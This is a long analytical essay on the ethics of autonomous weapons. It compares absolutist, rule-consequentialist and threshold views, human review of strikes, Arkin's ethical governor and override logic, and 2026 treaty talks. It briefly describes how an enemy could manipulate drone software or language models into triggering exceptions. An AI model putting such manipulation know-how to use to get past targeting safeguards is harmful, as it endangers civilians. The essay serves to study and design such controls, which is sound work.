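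A utilitarian could reply that he would say exactly that, and would expect a reasonable victim to accept it. Nagel anticipates this reply and answers that treating someone horribly puts you in a special relation to them, and that the justification may have to come from that relation and not from benefits to the world at large. He admits that this suggestion needs much more development. It explains why the fortress seems different from a rescue that can save only some people, but it will probably not persuade anyone who thinks that 1,000 soldiers have an equal claim to an explanation.

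Nagel has a good reply to another common complaint, that absolutists care more about keeping their hands clean than about other people's lives. Murder can dirty a person's hands only if it is already wrong, so the wish to keep them clean cannot be the reason for prohibiting it.

Nagel also points out that an absolute ban on *causing* the death of an innocent person would be incoherent, because in some situations innocent people will die whatever one does. A ban on deliberately killing them avoids this problem, since one can always refrain. This is useful for programmers because most clashes between prohibitions arise when someone has banned a result. The governor's rule against any damage to a hospital bans a result. A falling aircraft that can only hit one of two hospitals must break that rule, but it need not break a rule against attacking hospitals.

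A machine built on this view would spare the village by the fortress without even estimating the benefits of attacking it, because Nagel thinks it is already a mistake to consider such a measure. It would probably keep the prisoners in the camp, because their guards could justify that to them by explaining what awaits them at home, and nobody could justify handing them to torturers by citing Article 118. In the rooftop case, it could shoot the man because the shot would respond to the threat he appears to pose. If he turned out to be a villager, his death would be a terrible mistake but not a murder. The theory does not specify how certain the machine must be.

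Nagel doubts that absolute prohibitions can always be obeyed. He would keep to them unless the case for breaking one is "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain", as it might be for a people facing annihilation or enslavement. Even then, the violation "does not become all right", because the person is in a moral blind alley, where every course is wrong. People can get into one through their own fault, for instance by becoming engaged to two people at once, but Nagel suggests that circumstances could also leave an innocent person in one.

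It may be true of human life that both options can be wrong, but a machine cannot carry that out as an instruction. A program that returned "both options are wrong" would still do something next, even if it only kept flying. The designer has to choose between the two wrongs beforehand, without knowing the details, and Nagel offers no principle for making that choice.

### Rules chosen for their results

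Richard Brandt, an American utilitarian, replied to Nagel in the same issue of the journal. He agreed that soldiers should treat the rules against certain acts in war as absolutely binding, but he thought the rules' authority came from the long-term benefits of having armies accept them. This is a form of rule-consequentialism, the view that rules should be judged by their consequences and acts by the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) traces the view to George Berkeley in 1712.

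Brandt gave the practical case for following rules in a talk at West Point, which Rains and McRee (1980) printed in *The Proceedings of the War and Morality Symposium*. A field commander cannot be expected to add up probability-weighted long-term benefits and harms during combat. The officer "must go by a book", Brandt said, and someone has to write it. He argued that the right book is the one that would, if adopted, do most for the well-being of everyone affected, including the enemy. He thought nations would agree to such rules if they expected to fight some day but did not know whether they would be the stronger side.

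Rule-consequentialists care about results, but they argue against breaking a rule whenever doing so clearly seems to do more good, because people are bad at recognising such occasions. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* observes that most people believe the political party that would benefit them most would also be best for the country, which suggests that attempts at impartial calculation regularly go wrong. A commander whose friends were killed by the garrison is unlikely to be any more impartial.

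Critics then ask why the book should not include an exception for each case in which breaking the rule is best. With enough exceptions, following it would lead to the same acts as case-by-case calculation. Brandt answers that the rules have to be simple and clear enough for a human officer to use. This argument is weaker for a machine, which could store a million exceptions and check them in a moment. Even with a machine, though, lawyers have to be able to inspect the book, enemies have to be able to trust it, and each exception gives someone a condition to fake.

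In his reply to Brandt at West Point, also in Rains and McRee, Nagel identifies a deeper problem. Brandt would allow small nuclear weapons if the values at stake justified NATO in fighting with every legal weapon, and if nothing else could stop an invasion. Nagel remarked that this guides only the side that is in the right. The corresponding advice to the other side would be to surrender, which is useless because both sides think they are right. If each side may count its own ultimate values, each can set the stakes high enough to justify almost anything. Rules of war must instead be ones that mortal enemies can both accept.

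That is a strong reason to keep the importance of the cause out of the machine's inputs. The governor's necessity table is vulnerable here, because its user rates the importance of a target and the highest rating removes the limit on collateral damage. Robert Gurland, the third speaker, doubted that any rules would survive a real emergency, since war has no referee and a nation facing defeat will abandon them. Software does not panic, so it might follow the rules for longer than its owners would like, but the owners could then remove the rules.

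The content of Brandt's book is less certain than its authority. According to Shaw, who defends a utilitarian basis for the accepted rules of war, Brandt supports bans on acts that contribute little or nothing to victory, such as abusing prisoners. Attacking the village would contribute a great deal. A rule-utilitarian can still argue for banning it, on the grounds that commanders overestimate what terror achieves and each attack invites others, but the ban would depend on those predictions. Shaw also reports Walzer's complaint that utilitarianism endorses whatever conventions exist, or recommends setting them aside, but cannot create new ones.

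Brandt's approach appeals to programmers because the people writing the rules can resolve many conflicts in advance. They could require a camp to keep prisoners who face torture until another country accepts them. They could also require less certainty before stopping someone who is already shooting at civilians. Brandt wanted military specialists to help write the rules, because philosophers do not know which situations are likely to occur.

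R. M. Hare divided moral thinking into two levels. In *Rules of war and moral reasoning*, his reply to Nagel, Hare (1972) held that education should instil general principles with good consequences, so that people develop good characters, and that more specific principles can help in particular cases. He later called the first level intuitive and the second critical. At the critical level, people calculate impartially, both to choose the general principles and to decide what to do when those principles conflict.

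*Jus in Bello and the Sophisticated Utilitarian* applies a similar idea to officers. It recommends intensive moral training that gives them a real commitment to the rules of war, on the grounds that officers with this commitment will generally do the most good.

Bernard Williams raised a difficulty for two-level theories in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). A person cannot easily hold a principle as sacred while also regarding it as a device for producing good results. Under pressure, she will remember that it is a device and start calculating. In a machine, the two levels can be separate programs. The program that flies the mission can contain the ban on attacking civilians without any account of why the ban is useful, so it has no basis for recalculating whether to follow it.

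This design handles the fortress case easily because the mission software refuses. The prisoner case is harder because two general principles conflict, and only critical thinking can choose between them. If the mission software cannot think critically, it must wait for people who can. Waiting is acceptable in a camp, but the man on the rooftop may have killed ten people before anybody answers. The designer could give the machine its own critical level for such emergencies. However, the machine could then do the calculation that the separation was supposed to prevent during a mission, and it would need a reliable test for when to begin.

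### Prohibitions that give way

Threshold deontologists think rights take priority over calculation only up to a point. In a simple version, killing *n* innocent people is wrong unless it saves more than *kn* others, where *k* is large. In the fortress case, attacking the village would kill ten people and save 1,000, a ratio of 100. A machine following this rule would attack if *k* were 50 but not if it were 1,000. A fixed penalty in a utility function also acts as a threshold, even if the designer didn't intend one.

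Threshold deontology fits the beliefs of many people, who would refuse to kill one innocent person to save two but would hesitate to refuse if a whole city were at stake. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander argued in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) that any particular threshold is arbitrary. If killing someone becomes permissible at 1,000 lives, it is hard to explain why 999 were not enough. He also pointed out the strange implication that when 999 people are in danger, it might become permissible to endanger one more person to reach the threshold, then kill the innocent person and save everyone else.

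Defenders can reply that many real distinctions have vague boundaries. Heaps exist, for example, even though nobody can say how many grains make one. This reply helps a person, who can recognise a catastrophe without knowing where catastrophes begin, but a program needs an exact number for that boundary. A designer might compare the number to a speed limit, which is also somewhat arbitrary but better than no limit. This defence is sensible, but it justifies the number by the results of having it, as Brandt would, and no longer by the strength of anyone's rights.

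The threshold also makes the decision sensitive to small errors. With *k* at 50, killing ten villagers requires an expected saving of more than 500 lives. If the chance that the garrison will surrender is 60 per cent, the expected saving is 600 and the machine attacks, but at 40 per cent the saving falls to 400 and it does not. Commanders rarely know such a probability to within 20 percentage points, and an officer who wanted the attack could trigger it by raising the estimate.

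A rule can define its exception by the kind of disaster instead of by a number. The philosopher Igor Primoratz calls civilian immunity an "almost absolute" principle, which yields only to a narrowly defined "moral disaster" such as genocide or the expulsion of an entire community. Hayashi sides with critics who think such limits will not hold. One of them, Stephen Nathanson, says that this type of exception "opens the floodgates". A machine following Primoratz's view would spare the fortress village, because saving soldiers in one battle averts no such disaster. But in other cases it would have to judge whether a genocide was happening, which courts take years to decide.

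Primoratz was narrowing an earlier exception, the doctrine of supreme emergency that Walzer set out in *Just and Unjust Wars*. Walzer allows a political community to override the rights of innocent people only when the danger is imminent and of an extraordinary kind, such as conquest by the Nazis. He thought Britain's early bombing of German cities might have met this test while the country had no other means of resisting, but that the later bombing, after the threat of defeat had passed, did not. As Hayashi notes, Walzer denies that the speed or scope of a victory can create such an emergency, so the fortress fails his test.

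Walzer differs from a threshold deontologist mainly in his account of the rights that are overridden. In the passage that Arkin and colleagues quote, these rights are undiminished and "still standing at the very moment they are overridden". Leaders who override them may have had no choice, but they must accept the guilt. On a simple threshold view, the killing is permissible once enough lives are at stake, so there is nothing to feel guilty about. Walzer's position is thus close to Nagel's blind alley, except that Walzer is more willing to say what a leader should do.

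Bellamy (2022), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non combatants in war*, rejects the supreme emergency doctrine. He argues, among other things, that attacking civilians can never be a military necessity, because sound strategy directs a country's forces against the enemy's military. Brian Orend has called such a position "let justice be done though the heavens fall", and considers it unrealistic and unreasonable to demand that a people obey the rule and perish. Bellamy's strategic claim is probably right about most attacks on civilians, but Orend can still ask what a country should do in the rare case where the attack would work.

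It is also unclear why the survival of a state should justify what the survival of a person does not. Most people think that someone may not kill an innocent bystander to save his own life. If a million people may do so together, the numbers seem to matter, and Walzer's emergency looks like a very high threshold. If the numbers do not matter, Walzer needs to show that a community has a value beyond that of its members' lives.

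Walzer's supreme emergency doctrine and absolutism lead to almost the same design for machines. A supreme emergency concerns the fate of a whole people, which a drone above a village cannot assess, and Arkin and colleagues reserve any override on these grounds for humans. The doctrine does not help in the market or prisoner cases, which involve no threat to a community's survival, or in the rooftop case, where the difficulty is uncertainty about one man.

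### Whether a machine should follow stricter rules than a person

Even someone who accepts that rules can yield past a threshold or in a supreme emergency might want machines to obey an absolute rule. One argument is that any agent can mistake a false emergency for a real one, but a fleet of machines can do so repeatedly. Englert and colleagues describe a case in which you see a villain pulling a lever to send a trolley towards some workers. You shoot her, not knowing that the switch has rusted solid and the workers were never in danger.

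Suppose a fleet flies a million missions, and in ten of them killing ten civilians would save 1,000 people. The software recognises all ten emergencies, but it also wrongly detects one in every 1,000 ordinary missions. It will break the rule about 1,010 times, about 1,000 of them because of false alarms, and kill about 10,100 civilians to save 10,000 people. On these figures, even a utilitarian should prefer an absolute ban. But if false alarms occurred in only one mission in 10,000, about 1,100 people would die to save 10,000, and the utilitarian argument would favour the exception. The utilitarian case for a ban, unlike Nagel's objection to killing the villagers, therefore depends on the software's error rate, and it may weaken as AI improves.

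The same arithmetic applies to human soldiers, but they make many of their mistakes separately, and some will refuse an order that others obey. Thousands of machines with the same flaw could all detect the same false emergency in one afternoon, before anyone had investigated the first attack.

The risk of manipulation is another reason to make rules strict. An enemy who captures a drone can feed its software one false situation after another until something triggers an exception, which is impossible with a captured officer. Language models may be even easier to influence, since Chupilkin found that one added sentence changed how they weighed civilian deaths against success. An unconditional ban has no exception to trigger. But an enemy can still exploit a ban with wide margins, for instance by putting his guns beside a shrine, so the best protection is a narrow absolute rule, such as a ban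 on attacking civilians.

The argument from guilt is harder to assess. Walzer will let leaders override rights only if they are prepared to bear the guilt of having done so. A machine cannot bear guilt, and the "guilt" variable in Arkin's adaptor only restricts weapons. A consequentialist may reply that the victims die whether or not anyone feels remorse, and that guilt matters only if it makes people more careful. Others may answer that the officer who deployed the machine can feel guilty on its behalf. This seems possible if she chose that particular violation, but much less so if the machine chose it by applying a threshold set years earlier. The argument therefore supports denying machines the power to make exceptions, but doesn't settle whether people should have it.

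Nagel thought that attacking someone who is not the true object of one's hostility becomes like "a purely bureaucratic operation", in which the attacker does not face the victim as a person. If software can never face anyone as a person, this objection applies to its lawful attacks on soldiers as well as to its violations. It would then be an argument against autonomous weapons altogether, rather than for giving them stricter rules.

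None of these arguments shows that a machine should hold its fire whenever it is in doubt. A fleet can also repeat errors of inaction many times. In 1,000 rooftop cases like this one, a fleet that always held its fire would let about 9,000 people die, while one that always shot would mistakenly kill about 100 villagers. An absolute ban on attacking known civilians does not settle this case, and a high certainty threshold gives a bad result. A lower threshold for people who are already shooting at civilians would help, though an enemy might learn to stage such scenes. Because a drone has no life to lose, it could also draw the man's fire or put itself between him and the road, which few people could be asked to do. A drone with the 2009 governor would have flown on instead.

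## Leaving the weighing or the exception to a human

Nobody has written down when eight civilian deaths become excessive, or exactly when a prohibition should yield, so a designer may prefer to leave those decisions to people. A commander can judge proportionality before the mission begins. Alternatively, the machine can estimate the harm during the mission, and a person can decide whether it is excessive. In a third arrangement, the machine applies every rule by itself, but only a person may set one aside.

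### Judging the harm before the mission

Zając thinks we should ask whether people can sometimes make proportionality judgements for a machine ahead of time, not whether the machine can make them. He proposes three ways people could do this.

The simplest way to avoid having a machine weigh proportionality is to use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians. Proportionality matters only if civilians or their property are close enough to be harmed and precautions cannot remove the danger. Zając expects such cases to be rare at sea, in the air, and in places such as deserts and fortified zones. Amoroso objects that such narrow limits would make the weapons "pointlessly expensive". Zając replies that military planners want air and naval supremacy most.

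This proposal removes the weighing but makes recognition more important, since airliners and merchant ships share the air and sea with military craft. The claim that an area has no civilians is also only a prediction. If a commander declares a valley empty after an evacuation but ten families have stayed, a machine that assumes everyone there is a fighter will attack them. The boundary should limit where the machine may attack, but should never count as evidence of who someone is.

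In the second proposal, a senior commander approves a strike on a particular target and sets a limit on the incidental harm it may cause. The machine estimates the harm and attacks only if the estimate is within the limit. Zając compares this to ordinary strikes in which a pilot follows limits from headquarters. He adds that a pilot who wants the strike to go ahead may lower the estimate, perhaps without noticing, while a machine has no such wish. But a pilot may notice something nobody anticipated, such as a white flag on the roof.

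The third proposal sets a "price tag", Zając's term for the acceptable harm for each type of target. Every few days, commanders would decide how many civilian deaths would be acceptable for destroying an ordinary tank in one sector of the front, and the machine could then attack the tanks it found there. He limits the proposal to military hardware in wars of attrition, where destroying a tank nearly always weakens the enemy. Because the machine cannot detect when a particular tank matters more than usual, it would treat that extra value as zero. Zając concludes that the machine would be more cautious than a human crew.

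That is true only if commanders base the price tag on the least valuable tank the machine might find. If they use the average value, the machine will accept too much harm when it attacks any tank worth less than that. Zając admits that the machine may also hit broken-down or abandoned tanks, and expects commanders to allow for such mistakes. A price tag also covers many attacks, so a single decision to accept two deaths per tank permits up to 400 deaths if the machine attacks 200 tanks.

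The lawyer Marcus Wagner objects that nobody can determine in advance what destroying a radar station will be worth at a particular moment. Zając answers that artillery shells and torpedoes also take time to arrive, so some advance judgement must be possible. Amoroso fears that price tags would reduce proportionality to counting. Zając replies that soldiers already make tens of thousands of similar tactical decisions in every war, and that a rule from experienced people would make those decisions more consistent. A price tag has the same form as a row in Arkin's necessity table but is less crude, because a commander who knows the sector sets it and it soon expires.

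### How long the judgement lasts

How long an advance judgement stays valid, which Zając calls its "expiry date", depends on the target. A rail link that supplies an army will probably matter as much tomorrow as it does today, but a house at the centre of the enemy's defences may be unimportant within an hour.

Under Article 57(2)(b), the duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack continues after launch, but a machine out of contact may not receive word that the situation has changed. Suppose that at eight in the morning a commander accepts up to four civilian deaths for destroying a bridge, because an enemy column will cross it at noon. At ten the column takes another road. The machine arrives at eleven, estimates that three civilians will die, and attacks. Its estimate of the harm is current, but it is relying on a three-hour-old estimate of the military advantage. It would have called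 off the attack if a crowded bus had raised the expected deaths above four, but it had no way to learn that the column had changed route.

Zając replies that a pilot or submarine crew out of contact could make the same mistake, and that the machine's strike would be no more criminal than theirs. This is a fair point about blame, but a designer can still choose what the machine does when it loses contact. The limit could drop to zero at a fixed time, or the machine could require fresh confirmation every half hour. If a target has a 5 per cent chance of losing its value in any hour, the original judgement has a 74 per cent chance of still holding after six hours and a 29 per cent chance after a day. An enemy could exploit an expiry rule by jamming communications until the approval lapsed. That risk seems acceptable when a strike is likely to kill civilians, but perhaps not when the target is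 a warship on an empty sea.

### Asking a person at the time

A person who judges the harm during the mission can account for changes to the plan. Zając suggests that when the link is too weak for remote control, the machine could send its damage estimate to the commander and wait for a decision. The commander still needs enough time to think and must be willing to disagree with the estimate.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and killed both crew members. British investigators found that the operators had about a minute to decide, and that Patriot crews learned in training to trust the system. Israeli sources told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they spent about 20 seconds on each person a program called Lavender marked for attack, mostly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli army disputed the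 magazine's account.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured deference more directly in an experiment published in 2024. They gave an identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, some of whom received advice from a machine. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to trust it too much, while those with the least knowledge tended to distrust it. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the result is only a rough guide to how officers behave.

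Most of the recent work offers arguments rather than measurements, including the 2026 warnings from Dorsey about anchoring and from Human Rights Watch about hurried reviews. The Cove, an Australian Army publication, offers units draft procedures for AI-assisted targeting because formal doctrine does not yet include any.

Reports from current wars show that human control alone does not protect civilians. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), people still control today's drones, though very remotely, but the United Nations attributes 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan this year to drones. We cannot tell from this figure whether the operators trusted bad information, had too little time or meant to kill civilians.

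People are also unreliable without machine advice. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for human judgement from his experience in Afghanistan, where his Ranger platoon spent 27 hours in a single firefight in 2009. But his title is a reminder that human judgement fails too, and a reviewer near the end of such a fight may be glad to let a machine decide.

Suppose software badly underestimates the harm in five of every 100 strikes it proposes. A reviewer who re-examines the evidence might catch four of the five, while one with 20 seconds might catch one. In both cases, the remaining strikes would be recorded as approved by a human, so someone reading the records could learn little about how much protection the review gave.

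Two changes might help. Before they see the machine's estimate, reviewers could state the most harm they would accept, which would stop them from adjusting the limit to fit the estimate. An army could also add simulated strikes that contain deliberate errors to training sessions and measure how many each reviewer rejects. Airport security services test their screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags.

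### Arkin's responsibility advisor

In the third arrangement, people accept the machine's rules before the mission and the machine then enforces them. Arkin and colleagues built part of a "responsibility advisor" for this purpose. They were answering the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued it would be unjust to blame a commander for a war crime committed by a fully autonomous robot. They thought the problem was solvable if named people explicitly accepted responsibility at every stage.

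An operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their last training, which the program checks against a central record. The operator chooses from missions that a commander has already approved. The program then presents the mission's obligations one at a time, such as an order to engage convoys, and the operator must acknowledge each. After each one, it shows related cases from the news with the laws that applied. It then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the advisor passes the rules to the governor.

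The operator therefore reviews every target the robot has orders to attack, but only the newest prohibitions on attacking. Arkin and colleagues assume that training has covered the older prohibitions. The full list might be too long to read carefully, but the few prohibitions most relevant to the mission area would be worth repeating.

An experimenter posing as an inexperienced user tested the advisor on two missions: the cemetery mission and one based on a video in which an Apache helicopter crew was told to kill a wounded man. The advisor displayed the right rules both times. The test did not show whether operators who read the rules would make better decisions.

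A typed name establishes who is responsible for a mission, but does less to show that the person could have foreseen what went wrong. Arkin and colleagues argue that people can inspect an ethical robot's beliefs, but they limit this claim to robots that don't learn. Modern systems usually learn to recognise objects from examples, so an operator can read and accept an order to engage convoys with no way to know that the software will mistake a line of ambulances for one.

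### Two keys and one override

Whenever someone lifts a prohibition during a mission, Arkin and colleagues want a safeguard like the two-key permission for changing the encoded law. Two authorised people must each send a valid message, in the right order, and neither message may come from the aircraft. The program shows the operator each prohibition at stake, the reasons for it and any expert opinion on similar cases. The operator must tick each prohibition before the program lifts it. The program then notifies military lawyers and international authorities.

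As with changes to the encoded law, the value of the second key depends on who holds it. If two people would each wrongly approve one request in ten, both would wrongly approve one in 100 if they judged independently, but one in ten if the second always followed the first. Arkin and colleagues suggest giving the keys to the operator and the operator's immediate superior, who can give the operator orders. A legal adviser outside that chain of command would be a better choice for the second key. The notice to the authorities may deter misuse, but it goes out after the override, so it cannot prevent the attack.

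Stopping an attack requires only one person, who can do it at once. The design handles both commands with one logical operation, "exclusive or", which permits fire when exactly one of two statements is true. The operator's command therefore reverses whatever the governor has decided:

| Governor's decision | Does the operator reverse it? | Result in Arkin's design | Result if people can only stop attacks |
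|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | No | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| Hold fire | Yes | Fire | Hold fire |
| Fire | No | Fire | Fire |
| Fire | Yes | Hold fire | Hold fire |

Using one command both to cancel a permitted attack and to authorize a forbidden one is dangerous. Suppose the governor permits an attack, and the operator sees a bus and reverses the decision. A second later the governor detects the bus too and withdraws its permission. If the operator's command is still active, it now reverses the governor's decision to hold fire. The two-key requirement should prevent the attack, but only if the software checks for the second key again whenever the governor's decision changes.

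The last column avoids this problem by using a different formula:

Fire = governor permits AND NOT operator stops

No human command can turn a refusal into an attack under this formula, however many people agree to it.

### Whether an override should only restrain

The override undercuts the robot's responsibility to refuse unlawful orders, because two key-holders can lift the ban on attacking hospitals and have the robot bomb one. Arkin and colleagues reply that the override makes the robot an extension of the soldier, so the people who ordered the attack bear all the responsibility. This helps prosecutors but doesn't protect the patients, and the overridden robot carries out an order that human troops might have kept refusing. Arkin and colleagues concede that it "may be wise to omit" this kind of override entirely.

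The main argument for keeping it is that the governor can be wrong. It may misclassify a warehouse as a hospital, or enforce a programmer's safety margin that the law does not require. In the rooftop case, an officer on the ground may know that the man with the machine gun is an attacker, while the drone's confidence is still only 90 per cent.

People can correct all of these errors without setting aside the law. The officer could supply the missing fact, and the governor could then apply the same prohibitions to better evidence. Commanders could relax a safety margin if the software stored it as a rule of engagement. Some officers would lie about the facts to get an attack approved, so a second person should have to confirm any correction that removes protection. But a false statement that a hospital is a warehouse leaves a clearer record of wrongdoing than a ticked box.

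Supreme emergency, Walzer's exception for a people facing catastrophe, is the remaining argument for letting an override lift the law itself. A government in that position has other weapons and, usually, time to deliberate, so it doesn't need that control on a drone operator's console. On balance, an override during a mission should only restrain the drone. An operator who wrongly halted it at the rooftop could leave ten people to die, but a stop cannot make the drone attack people the law protects.

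### What governments and the Red Cross want

The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that this means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. All three arrangements could therefore satisfy the directive, including a weight that a commander set days earlier. The directive separately defines semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) says that some weapons are semi-autonomous only because of policy, since they could technically operate without that selection.

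On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, and the update was still pending in late July. US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a hurried revision could weaken testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The memorandum also bars companies from disabling AI models that the military has deployed (Constantin, 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*), which leaves the power to stop such a system with the military.

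Congress has considered making the phrase more precise. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a bill that would require human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, manual control as a fail-safe, and records of how the system selected its targets. Another provision would forbid using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the text does not describe what that judgement would look like. A reviewer who has only 20 seconds to decide and a button to stop the attack might meet both the supervision and judgement requirements.

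The ICRC has recommended since 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot adequately predict. It wants other autonomous weapons used only where there are no civilians, with limits on the kinds of target, the area and the duration of use, and with people able to intervene in time. These limits resemble Zając's first proposal combined with a stop command, and they would rule out most uses of his price tags near civilians. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, goes further. Hale (2026) reports in *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped* that he wants a global ban and insists that only humans make life-and-death decisions.

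States met in Geneva in November 2026 for a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on a rulebook. About 100 countries backed binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Russia delayed the opening by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines.

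The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. The agreement left open whether the rules would be binding. The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called it a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC had wanted binding rules drafted within a year, and it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate them (ICRC, 2026). Before the meeting, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had warned that a failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed.

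Some observers suggest negotiating outside the convention, where no single state could block a treaty. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in the 1990s and got their treaty, but the United States and Russia never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons could also bind only the states that already want limits, though it might still put pressure on the others.

### Whether machines may target people at all

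*Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), posted on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December, renewed the call for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, told NPR during the Geneva talks that letting an algorithm determine who lives or dies crosses a moral red line, and that better technology cannot fix this. Like Nozick's side constraints, her objection would hold even if the machine made fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

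Zając sees nothing inhuman in following an algorithm that people of sound moral judgement have written beforehand. Doctors do this in emergency triage, and health services used formulas to decide who received COVID vaccines first. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a triage formula allocates scarce help while a targeting formula selects people to kill. But it shows that fixing a rule in advance need not disrespect the people it affects.

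Zając also argues that programmers and commanders, not autonomous weapons, make the decisions in the relevant sense. Hinds agrees that the commander remains accountable, and adds that nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law. But a commander who approves attacks on "enemy fighters in sector four" has not decided that any particular man should die. That approval is not enough for someone who thinks each victim is owed such a decision. People who care mainly about results will ask instead whether the man, or the civilians near him, would be safer if a frightened 19-year-old made the choice. If machines became clearly better at sparing civilians, a ban on autonomous weapons would lead to more civilian deaths, and its supporters would have to accept that openly.

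A more practical reason to treat people differently from hardware is that a person can surrender, collapse from a wound or stop fighting within seconds, and these changes are the hardest for software to recognise. A tank seldom loses its military character so quickly. A ban on targeting people would therefore remove many of the hardest judgements while still allowing most of the attacks on tanks, artillery and air defences that Zając discusses. But tanks usually have people inside them, so states drafting such a ban would have to decide whether a machine may still fire at a tank when its crew begin to climb out.
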